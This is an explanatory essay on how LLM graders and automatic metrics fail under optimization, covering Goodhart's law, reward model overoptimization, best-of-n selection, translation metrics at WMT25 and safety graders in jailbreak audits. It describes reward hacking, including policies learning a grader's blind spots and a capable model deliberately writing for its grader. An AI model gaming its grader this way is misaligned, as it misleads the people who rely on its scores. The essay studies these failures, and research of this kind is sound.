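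A grader that agreed with human raters in one study may do poorly when its labels are used for a different purpose. For example, the operator of a content filter may want to remove every comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading, while the raters labeled many of those comments "not toxic". A grader that matched the raters could leave those comments up. In tests on 11 rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that models also differ widely in which label they choose when more than one is reasonable. When models judged a summary "not fluent", they would also have accepted "fluent" between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. On that task, choosing a grader by a standard agreement statistic added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

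The mechanism is more certain than the size of the loss, because no human ratings of the "select all that apply" kind existed for these tasks and the researchers had to simulate them under a range of assumptions. Their remedy requires fairly few ratings, though. Collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items let them choose graders almost as well as if they had known how people settle unclear cases.

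Unclear cases, where people might defend either grade, may also become more common after the study. If they make up 5% of the sample, the grader's decisions on them hardly affect kappa. But a model trained against a lenient grader could learn to write many more of them, because they would be an easy source of reward.

### From the study to later scores

The case for reusing a grader rests on five premises:

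1. In the sample, the grader's ratings matched the reference labels at a known rate.
2. The reference labels reflect the quality that the developer cares about.
3. The sample represents the validation population.
4. The grader that scores the new outputs has the same model, prompt, rubric and settings.
5. The grader's error rates in the validation population also hold in the deployment population.

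If all five are true, the new scores are about as accurate as the old ones. The study measures how closely the grader's scores match the reference labels. Clear rating instructions make those labels more meaningful, random sampling makes the sample representative, and a fixed model version helps keep the grader the same. But the study provides no evidence that the error rates carry over, because nobody in it rated outputs from the deployment population.

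It is tempting to think that an unchanged grader must have unchanged error rates. The false-positive rate, however, is an average over kinds of bad answer:

false-positive rate = sum over all kinds of (share of bad answers that are of this kind) × (share of this kind that the grader accepts)

A fixed grader accepts each kind of bad answer at a fixed rate, but the share of each kind depends on the system that writes the answers. A new system will produce a different mix. If nobody used the grader to build or choose that system, the new mix could make the grader look either better or worse. Optimizing against the grader shifts the mix towards the bad answers it accepts.

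### A rare kind of bad answer

In the running example, the grader accepted 90 of 100 good answers and 10 of 100 bad ones. Suppose that 2% of the original model's bad answers are blind-spot answers, a kind that the grader always accepts, such as answers that cite a convincing but invented source. The chance that a sample of 100 bad answers contains none of them is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The developer would need 149 bad answers for a 95% chance of including at least one. A typical sample of 100 would contain only two, which would look like any other false positives.

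Since the false-positive rate is 10% overall, the grader must accept about 8.2% of the other bad answers. Now suppose training makes blind-spot answers half of all bad answers. The false-positive rate becomes

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.082 ≈ 0.54

If half of all answers are still good, observed agreement falls from 0.90 to 0.68, kappa from 0.80 to about 0.36, and the share of accepted answers that are good from 90% to 62%. These figures fall even though the grader would still give each individual answer the same verdict.

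Repeated filtering could shift the mix of good, blind-spot and other bad answers. In a simplified version of this process, each round the developer discards the answers that the grader rejects, and the next model produces the three types in the proportions that remain.

| Rounds of filtering | Good answers | Blind-spot answers | Other bad answers | Grader accepts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
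| 0 | 50% | 1% | 49% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 90% | 2% | 8% | 84% | 27% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 0.1% | 90% | 98% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% | 0% | 91% | 100% |
| 37 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 95% | 100% |

Three rounds of filtering raise the share of good answers to 97%, but by then the grader accepts almost all of the remaining bad ones. The share of good answers then falls slowly, because the grader accepts every bad answer in its blind spot but only 90% of good answers. The acceptance rate keeps rising, so the developer would not see this decline in the grader's scores. In practice, a model might also learn to write good answers that the grader accepts more often, which would slow or prevent the decline.

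*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) studies the same problem in reward models, graders that learn from human ratings. A reward model can have a low average error on its training data and still lead to a bad policy. In a post of the same name, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. If the training data contain almost no harmful answers with cat emojis in place of spaces, a reward model can wrongly give such answers a high reward with hardly any effect on its average error. The policy may then learn to write them.

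In general, this failure is possible whenever some bad policy's outputs make up a smaller share of the data than the average error the developer tolerates. If the developer tolerates an error of 5% of the reward range, 20 bad policies with no outputs in common are enough to make every dataset unsafe, because no dataset can give all of them more than 5%. Real chatbots can write bad answers in far more than 20 styles. However, this is a worst-case theorem, which shows that a reward model with such a flaw could fit the data, but not how often training would produce one.

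### Best-of-*n* with normal errors

Some errors do much less damage. Suppose that, among a model's answers to one prompt, true quality and grader score have a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*. Both are in standard deviations from their averages. An answer with a score of *s* then has an expected quality of *r* × *s*, because whatever part of quality the score doesn't predict averages zero at every score. Best-of-*n* looks only at the score, so

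expected rise in quality = *r* × expected rise in grader score

The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average. If *r* is 0.7, best-of-16 therefore raises the grader score by 1.77 standard deviations and quality by 0.7 × 1.77 = 1.24. Quality improves less than the score does, but it keeps improving as *n* grows.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the same relationship in the grader's own units. If the score is quality plus independent normal noise, the real part of any rise in score is

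variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

This fraction equals *r*², so a correlation of 0.7 means that about half of each extra point is real. A developer who knows *r* can discount the score accordingly. Under these assumptions, a higher score always means higher expected quality. But in the paper's experiments, quality eventually fell as the score rose, so some other kind of error must have been involved.

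### A narrower range of quality

Like the ICC, correlation falls when the outputs are more alike, even if the grader's errors are no larger. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 in the study and the grader adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.75. The correlation between quality and score is then 1/√(1² + 0.75²) = 0.80. If the new outputs vary only half as much in quality, it becomes

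0.5/√(0.5² + 0.75²) ≈ 0.55

This effect, known as restriction of range, also works in reverse, so a study that pools weak and strong systems will report a higher correlation than it would for the strong systems alone. A developer who wants to rank the strong systems needs the correlation measured on just those systems. The narrower range of quality doesn't make the grader less useful to someone who only needs each score to be within a point of the truth.

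Selecting outputs by their scores also narrows the range of scores. If scores and quality are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.80 among all outputs falls to 0.48 among the top-scoring 10% and to 0.38 among the top 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal errors the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome "benign" because the expected quality of the selected outputs still rises. A developer who finds a low correlation among selected outputs should check how good they are before concluding that the grader has failed.

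### Errors that selection finds

Suppose the grader with a correlation of 0.7 has a flaw that gives one output in 1,000, regardless of its quality, a score five standard deviations above the average. The flaw lowers the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.69, and a study of 200 outputs has an 82% chance of containing no affected outputs. Best-of-*n* is far more likely to find one, because it searches many outputs for the highest score.

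| *n* | Rise in quality without the flaw | Rise in quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 1.76 | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 2.27 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 2.70 | 0.00 |

With 16 outputs, the flaw hardly matters. With 1,000, it has a 63% chance of affecting at least one output, in which case best-of-*n* picks an output of average quality. If the flaw affected only outputs two standard deviations below average, best-of-1,000 would do about 0.4 standard deviations worse than picking an output at random.

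Mathematicians study this problem by looking at the tails of the error distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, probability falls more slowly at the extremes than in any exponential distribution, so extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score is most likely due to one huge error, so it is weak evidence of quality.

| Errors | Expected quality as selection becomes stricter | Source |
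|---|---|---|
| Jointly normal with quality, and varying less than quality | Keeps rising | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Exponential, with quality limited to a fixed range | Rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Heavy-tailed and independent of quality, with quality much lighter-tailed | Falls back to the average of unselected outputs | Kwa and colleagues |
| Heavy-tailed and largest for bad outputs | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

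*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is the source of the result for independent heavy-tailed errors. It also shows that a policy can exploit such errors while staying very close to the original model, because a rare output with an extreme error is enough to raise its average score. Majka and El-Mhamdi's worst case shows how much it matters whether errors depend on quality. In one version of their model, once the score threshold is high enough, doubling it cuts expected quality to about a quarter.

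El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors is that selecting a fraction of outputs smaller than √(1/*r*² − 1), where *r* is the correlation, may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, that fraction is almost half. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995, and best-of-16 about 0.998. No grader of open-ended text comes close to either figure. But the rule is very pessimistic for normally distributed errors, for which stricter selection never does harm. An ordinary agreement study has too few extreme scores to show which kind of error a grader makes.

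There is some evidence that real errors are not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though one, for random strings of tokens, was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues think heavy-tailed errors are unlikely in these models. But their reassuring theorems assume that errors don't depend on quality, and the researchers expect that assumption to fail in practice.

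Many graders that use rubrics score from 1 to 5 or give only a pass or fail, so they can't produce extreme scores. That rules out heavy tails in the strict sense, but it doesn't make a grader safe to optimize against. The grader in the running example gives only two verdicts, and after repeated filtering, half of the model's output still consisted of blind-spot answers.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

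The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

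Regressional Goodhart is the normal case above. Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score, so the chosen outputs are worse than their scores indicate. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization produces outputs unlike those in which people observed the relationship between score and quality. Sometimes the grader has learned too simple a rule. If longer answers are better throughout the original sample, a reward model could learn that longer is always better, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes. In other cases the relationship itself changes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter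 commutes. But self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars stuck behind them waited indefinitely. The running example is also closest to extremal Goodhart, because blind-spot answers were rare in the original sample.

Causal Goodhart happens when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, so choosing the longest of several existing answers may well pick an informative one. But training a model to write longer answers changes length directly, and the model can do this by padding. This helps explain why a grader may be useful for best-of-*n* and harmful as a training signal, even if its correlation with human raters is the same in both cases. In a similar example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a teacher who trains general test-taking skills may make scores on two tests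 less closely related.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone exploits a measure to serve their own goals. In one possibly apocryphal example, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Reinforcement learning can exploit a grader without such an adversary, because the algorithm reinforces any output that scores well, whether or not the policy has any representation of the grader. A more capable model might work out how it is being graded and deliberately write for the grader. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that its 2022 models were too weak to do this and that its measured trends may break down for models that can.

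### When agreement can survive optimization

Purely random errors are safe to train against. If the grader in the running example accepted every bad answer 10% of the time and every good answer 90% of the time, no bad answer could earn an average reward above 0.1. Training would favour good answers over bad ones, but wouldn't favour any bad answer over another. If the grader instead accepts ten particular bad answers every time, the policy can learn to produce more like them.

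A single agreement study can't show whether the grader's errors are random or fixed, but the developer can test this by running the grader again on the ten bad answers it accepted. It would accept about one of them again if its errors were random, and all ten if they were fixed. This check needs no new human ratings, although it can't reveal a blind spot that the sample missed.

Agreement is also more likely to carry over to another set of outputs if the grader responds to quality itself rather than to features that usually accompany it. Chen and colleagues test this directly by changing one feature of an answer and checking whether the verdict changes when it should. A grader that rewards padding or ignores a deleted hedge would fail this test even if its kappa on ordinary answers were high.

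Finally, agreement can survive if the new outputs stay close enough to the old ones. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in quality that holds for any kind of error:

rise in quality ≥ (rise in grader score − √[(1 − *r*²) × χ²]) / *r*

Here *r* is the correlation across the original model's outputs, and both rises are measured in standard deviations across those outputs. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new outputs have moved from the old ones. It equals the average ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, taken over the new outputs, minus 1. It grows quickly when a rare output becomes common.

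For best-of-*n*, χ² is *n*²/(2*n* − 1) − 1 if no two outputs have the same score. If scores are normally distributed and *r* is 0.7, the bound guarantees that best-of-4 raises quality by at least 0.31 standard deviations, however the errors arise. At *n* = 12, the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. For best-of-16, it shows only that quality cannot fall by more than 0.23 standard deviations, whereas with normal errors quality would rise by 1.24. If *r* were 0.9, the bound would guarantee a rise of at least 0.66 for best-of-16.

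A correlation measured on the original outputs can therefore support modest selection without any assumption about the shape of the errors. But the developer needs the correlation among answers to the same prompt, not one pooled over many prompts. The bound also applies only if the original model could have produced every output of the new one, even if rarely. Even when that condition holds, long training can make χ² so large that the bound is too loose to be useful.

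## Choosing outputs and training data by grader score

An agreement study usually pools answers to many prompts, while best-of-*n* compares answers to a single prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. A grader can do well in one setting and poorly in the other. Reranking, minimum Bayes risk decoding and data filtering also select text by grader score. These methods differ in how directly the scores affect the outputs evaluated later.

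### Four ways to select with a grader

Best-of-*n* selects outputs directly by grader score, keeping only the highest-scoring one for each prompt. Reranking applies the same rule to candidates from any source, such as several different systems. Translation researchers often rerank with a quality-estimation metric, an automatic grader that scores a translation against its source text without using a human translation for comparison.

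Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, also common in translation, uses metrics that do need a reference translation, which is a translation the metric treats as correct. A new text has none, so the candidates stand in for it:

1. The system generates *n* candidate translations.
2. The metric scores each candidate against every candidate in turn, as if the second were the reference translation.
3. The system returns the candidate with the highest average score.

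With 128 candidates, this takes 128 × 128 = 16,384 comparisons. The winner is the candidate that the metric rates as most similar to the rest. If many candidates share a mistake, a metric that doesn't use the source text may well score a translation with that mistake higher than one without it.

Data filtering is less direct, because the grader chooses a new model's training examples and so affects its outputs only through what the model learns from them. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this indirect interference, and calls choosing the outputs themselves direct interference. The paper's general term, metric interference, covers any case in which developers use a metric to build a system and then evaluate the system with the same metric or a related one.

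### The best answer to one prompt

Suppose the original model in the running example answers every prompt well half the time. Best-of-4 with the pass/fail grader, choosing at random among the accepted answers, would raise the share of good answers from 50% to 85%. Now suppose the model always answers half of the prompts well and always answers the other half badly. Best-of-4 would leave the share at 50%, because the four answers to each prompt would be all good or all bad. An agreement study with one answer per prompt could yield a kappa of 0.80 in both cases.

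Real prompts fall between these extremes. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg then compared the answer that GPT-5 scored highest with a random answer and with the answer that had the highest reference label:

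recovery = (quality of grader's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best choice − quality of random choice)

All three qualities are averages over prompts. A recovery of 0% means the grader does no better than chance, and 100% means it always picks the best answer. Over all answers, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47, but its choices recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice.

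Most of the 0.47 came from differences between prompts. Every model answered some prompts well and others poorly, and GPT-5 could often tell these prompts apart. But telling prompts apart doesn't help choose between two answers to the same prompt. Landesberg therefore split each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. Prompt averages made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. The correlation between the deviations, called the within-prompt correlation, was 0.27.

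The overall correlation depends little on whether the grader can tell which answer to a prompt is better, which is the ability that best-of-*n* needs. Within-prompt agreement contributes √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, to the overall 0.47. A grader whose scores tracked differences between prompts as well as GPT-5's, but not differences between answers to the same prompt, would still have a correlation of about 0.41. The within-prompt correlation is a better guide. Under the normal model of best-of-*n* it equals the recovery, and the predicted 27% is fairly close to the observed 21.0%.

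The reference labels in this test are scores stored with the dataset, and Landesberg does not show that people assigned them. The 21.0% is therefore the share of the gain as measured by those scores, and human raters might see a different share. A second test, on 512 mathematics problems, avoids this weakness because an exact check marks each answer right or wrong. Differences between problems made up only 30% of the variance in those labels. The two correlations were closer together than in the first test, at 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts, and recovery was 30%.

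Landesberg also tried five judges on 500 of the Chatbot Arena prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was too high for every judge, but it ranked the five judges in the same order as their recovery, while the within-prompt correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. A developer could have used the overall correlation to pick the best of these judges, but not to predict the gain from using that judge.

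The overall correlation is also easy to raise without improving the choices that matter. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it was no better at separating the original four answers. Rescaling the five judges' scores to match the labels raised their overall correlations by about 23% on average but hardly changed recovery, because it kept the answers in the same order.

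Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. This threshold is rough. The same table gives 0.17 as enough for 25% recovery, but GPT-5 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 and recovered less than 25%. Recovery was even lower in a small pilot that took all four answers from a single model, as developers normally do with best-of-*n*. GPT-4.1 mini recovered 2.2%, and its scores had a correlation with GPT-5.2's of 0.70 overall and 0.29 within prompts. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the exact recovery figure is unreliable.

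Machine translation shows a similar difference between levels. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), reports that large language models did well at scoring whole translation systems, but older metrics that use reference translations outperformed them on individual segments of text.

### Ties and pairwise grading

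GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. As a result, it gave the same score to both answers in 66.5% of pairs, whereas the reference labels tied in 16.1%. When GPT-5 did score two answers differently, it agreed with the labels about which was better 67.6% of the time. If ties count as coin tosses, the rate falls to 55.2%.

One way to reduce ties is to score each answer several times and average the results. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores cut the share with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy improved by only three percentage points, so averaging must have broken many of the ties in favor of a wrong answer.

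In a best-of-2 test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which answer was better, instead of scoring each separately, reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the separate scores tied but the labels marked one answer as better, pairwise grading usually picked one, and 78.5% of those picks were correct. GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't reflect. The pairs included 500 easy ones, each with a deliberately bad answer, so recovery would probably be lower for pairs of similar answers.

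The advantage of pairwise grading may not extend to larger sets of candidates. When Landesberg had judges compare all four answers to a prompt with one another, GPT-4.1 mini recovered 12.3% of the possible gain, compared with 26.2% from separate scores. For GPT-5 the figures were 68.6% and 79.8%. These tests used only 100 prompts for GPT-4.1 mini and 40 for GPT-5. GPT-5's 79.8% is also nearly four times what separate scores achieved on the full benchmark, so it is unclear what the small test measures. A larger analysis favoured pairwise grading, which recovered 51.3% against 20.7% for separate scores, but almost none of its prompts had a complete set of comparisons.

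In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models compare candidate translations in pairs and chose the one with the most votes. They report that, on the previous year's WMT data, this was a very clear improvement over scoring each candidate separately. Pairwise grading therefore seems worth testing on the number and kind of candidates that the developer will use.

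### Translations that score well on one metric

Selecting outputs by a grader's score can raise that score, but the gain is hard to interpret because it reflects both better outputs and the grader's errors. Pombal and colleagues examined this problem in translation with several metrics. COMET and BLEURT are neural metrics, which learn from human ratings of translations. BLEU and chrF are lexical metrics, which count the words or characters that a translation shares with a reference translation.

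The researchers had the model Tower-v2-7B translate English into Chinese. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model writes the most probable next piece of text at each step. For MBR decoding, the researchers generated 20 candidates for each text and used one metric at a time to choose among them.

| Method | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
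| MBR decoding with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Choosing translations with one neural metric, COMET or BLEURT, raised scores on that metric and slightly lowered scores on the other. Scores on both lexical metrics fell in either case. Choosing with COMET would therefore look like an improvement to someone who checked only COMET scores and a decline to someone who checked only BLEURT scores. In the other three translation directions tested, choosing with either neural metric raised scores on both, and only the lexical scores fell.

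Data filtering caused less disagreement between metrics. Pombal and colleagues trained small Gemma models on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, selected either at random or by one of three quality-estimation metrics. On each of these metrics, the model trained on data filtered with that metric scored highest. Filtering with CometKiwi raised the CometKiwi score from 67.79 to 72.99, but here chrF also rose, from 24.36 to 26.57, and BLEU rose from 21.70 to 26.16. Filtering beat random selection on most metrics, which differed mainly in which filter they ranked best.

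This supports the idea that interference weakens when the grader acts only through training data, but the comparison isn't controlled. The filtering test used a weaker model and a pool of very mixed quality, which left more room for real improvement. It also selected more strictly, keeping 0.8% of the pool, while MBR decoding kept one candidate in 20.

The researchers looked at individual translations to see where the disagreement came from. When they replaced Tower-v2-7B with the larger Tower-v2-70B, without using any metric to choose translations, COMET and chrF agreed more than 70% of the time about whether a translation had improved. When they applied MBR decoding with COMET, agreement fell to about 63%. Translations whose chrF score hadn't changed gained almost two COMET points on average. In ordinary comparisons between systems, a lead that large would mean people prefer the higher-scoring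 system about 95% of the time.

Comparison with human ratings showed the same distortion. Pombal and colleagues used WMT24 data to compare GPT-4, which hadn't used COMET, with a version of Tower-v2-70B that used it to choose translations. COMET scored Tower-v2 higher than the human ratings justified. Automatic metrics ranked Tower-v2 first in every language pair that year, but human raters didn't rank it first in all of them.

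Evaluating with a different metric, the usual precaution, may not be enough. Choosing translations with BLEURT inflated their COMET scores relative to their chrF scores, though less than choosing with COMET did. BLEURT and COMET, both neural metrics, correlate at 0.75 on individual translations, and metrics trained on similar data are likely to share some mistakes.

### What human raters thought of the chosen translations

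Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested this precaution with human raters. They generated 128 candidate translations of each text with Gemini 1.0 Pro and chose among them by MBR decoding or reranking. Raters marked the errors in translations of 400 texts for each of six language pairs.

Choosing translations with a single metric generally did no better than greedy decoding and sometimes did significantly worse, even though other neural metrics scored the chosen translations significantly higher. In one Chinese text, a seller says an item hasn't shipped yet but can go out that afternoon. Two of the metrics selected a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that single metrics now reward fluency at the expense of accuracy. Modern models already write fluently, so favoring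 fluency can improve it only slightly but can make translations much less accurate.

Combining metrics worked better. For each text, the researchers ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. Raters found significantly fewer or less serious errors in these translations than in the greedy ones. Averaging helps when the metrics have different weaknesses, because a candidate that exploits one metric's weakness will often rank poorly on another. Only one person rated each translation, but the same person rated every version of a given text, so differences in strictness between raters can't explain the result.

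In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) found much larger gains from a single metric, CometKiwi. They used it to choose among up to 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Four bilingual annotators then rated 50 English–Japanese segments per model from 0 to 100. Choosing from 1,024 candidates raised the average rating from 45.7 to 62.2 for the smallest model and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest. On this language pair, the metric's errors didn't outweigh the benefit of selection, even when selection was very strict.

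The different baselines help reconcile the two results. Tan and colleagues compared the chosen translation with one random sample, which can easily be worse than the greedy translation that Kovacs and colleagues used as their baseline. The smaller Qwen models also had much more room for improvement than Gemini, and the gain was smallest for the largest model. CometKiwi may have been good at rejecting poor translations, which weak models often produce, but not at choosing among competent ones.

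The study also shows why a drop in BLEU or chrF doesn't prove that translations got worse. Small models with many candidates never outscored larger models with one on BLEU or a variant of chrF. But human raters sometimes preferred the small model, and they gave the 3-billion-parameter model with 1,024 candidates a higher average score than the 14-billion-parameter model with one. Lexical metrics penalize good translations that use different words from the reference.

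For English–Icelandic, however, the lexical metrics seem to have been right. Neural scores rose steadily with more candidates, while lexical scores fell for every model except the largest. Tan and colleagues found that the chosen translations often mixed in words from unrelated languages, including Chinese, which the neural metrics failed to penalize. There were no human ratings for this pair, but a reader of Icelandic would be unlikely to consider such text an improvement.

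### Correcting the metric

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which estimates what the COMET score would have been without interference. They first score translations from a system that didn't use COMET, using COMET and several other metrics, and then fit a statistical model to predict the COMET score from the other scores. For the system that did use COMET, they use the model's predictions in place of the actual COMET scores. The correction requires no new human ratings.

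The researchers tested the method on WMT24 data by checking how well it compared Tower-v2 with other systems. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, takes into account how confident a metric is in each comparison:

soft pairwise accuracy = average of (1 − |*p* from human ratings − *p* from the metric|)

Here *p* is the *p*-value from a test of whether one system is better than the other, and the average runs over pairs of systems. A value of 1 would mean that the metric matched the human ratings perfectly.

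| Metric | All pairs with Tower-v2 | Pairs with other strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |

The correction made almost no difference over all pairs and only a small difference among strong systems. Switching to MetricX or XCOMET was slightly worse than keeping COMET, even though COMET had chosen Tower-v2's translations. MINTADJUST can't remove a distortion that also affects the metrics it relies on. Other versions of the method reached up to 0.8656, but the researchers compared them on the same test data, so part of the best version's lead may be due to luck.

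### Human and automatic rankings at WMT25

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which used only automatic scores, warned that its ranking might favour systems that rerank their outputs or use MBR decoding. WMT had planned to reduce this bias by using a panel of language models as judges. For most languages, the ranking combined two such judges with three trained metrics. Some entrants had already used the same judging method as a reward in training.

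The clearest case is Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system trained by reinforcement learning. According to *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation* (2025), its composite reward was meant to improve alignment with both human preferences and evaluation metrics. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the reward included XCOMET-XXL and a judge based on DeepSeek V3. The automatic ranking used a smaller version of XCOMET and the same kind of judge based on other language models, so the metrics used to rank the system were closely related to those used to train it.

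Automatic scores ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also evaluated. Human ratings put it statistically tied with the top translation in only two of those 15, English–Italian and English–Korean. It usually ranked somewhat lower, such as second for English–Czech and fifth or sixth for English–Estonian. For English–Japanese, it ranked between eighth and twelfth.

The gap between the human and automatic rankings was widest for Egyptian Arabic. Human ratings put Shy-hunyuan-MT between eleventh and sixteenth, with an average of 3.2 out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that quality-estimation metrics would probably miss. Several other systems scored just as badly with human raters, so training on metrics may not have caused the error, but the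 error did not lower Shy-hunyuan-MT's automatic rank.

In 10 language pairs, the system still had the best human ratings among entries with restricted training data. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that its reward explains the gap between the two rankings. They saw similar gaps for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or reranking. The entries differed in many other ways, so WMT25 can't isolate the effect of the reward, but it does show that first place on a metric may mean much less for a system that optimized for a related metric.

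### Safety graders and repeated attempts

Researchers who test a model's safeguards look for its worst outputs. They use attacks, which are methods of getting a model to comply with harmful requests, and may try thousands of times per request. An attack usually counts as successful on a request if a grader flags any of the outputs as harmful, so each additional attempt gives the grader another chance to flag a harmless output by mistake.

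*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits automated safety graders. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. A grader called StrongREJECT scored the outputs, and people labelled only those it had flagged. The labellers used a five-point scale and counted partial compliance as harmful even if the information was wrong. Four other safety graders then judged the labelled outputs.

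Those four graders did little better than guessing, with an average accuracy of 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the outputs. On outputs from the simplest method, which sends the request unchanged, one grader was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B.

A grader can have near-chance accuracy on these outputs and still be accurate overall. Most attempts produce a refusal or something irrelevant, which is easy to grade, and StrongREJECT had already removed most such cases. It had also wrongly flagged every harmless output in the sample, so other graders were more likely than usual to misgrade those outputs too. If StrongREJECT flagged 5% of all outputs, and another grader correctly graded 55% of those and all of the rest, the second grader's overall accuracy would be nearly 98%.

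The flagged outputs matter most for the reported success of an attack, and the key figure is precision, the share of flagged outputs that people also consider harmful. The paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports 6,642 labelled outputs in one place and 6,442 in another, but the two batches of labels add up to 6,642. It also describes 1,437 outputs as harmful ("78%") and 5,205 as harmless ("22%"), although 1,437 is about 22% of the total. The paper says that outputs become rarer as the harm rating rises, which suggests that the counts are right and the percentages were swapped. StrongREJECT's precision in the sample would then be about 22%.

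The researchers correct each attack's success rate with a simple formula:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

At a precision of 22%, a reported success rate of 90% is corrected to about 20%. The correction can also change how attacks rank, because each attack has its own precision. In one example, an attack that generates many outputs and keeps the most harmful-looking one had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one. This would happen if much of its apparent success came from false positives.

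Using several graders doesn't reliably solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the four graders agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. Each grader was also much less accurate than usual on outputs that the other three had all misjudged. Combining metrics helped Kovacs and colleagues because the metrics made different mistakes, whereas these safety graders seem to make many of the same ones.

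The correction is approximate because it assumes one flagged output per successful request, but an attack may produce several. If each flagged output had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful output would be 71% with five flagged outputs and 92% with ten. The grader probably repeats its mistakes on the same request, so the true chance is likely to be lower. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request for this reason.

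The formula also leaves out harmful outputs that the grader missed, so it can only lower the success rate. Nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT had scored as safe. Estimating how many of those were harmful would require human labels for a random sample.

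## Choosing and merging systems by grader score

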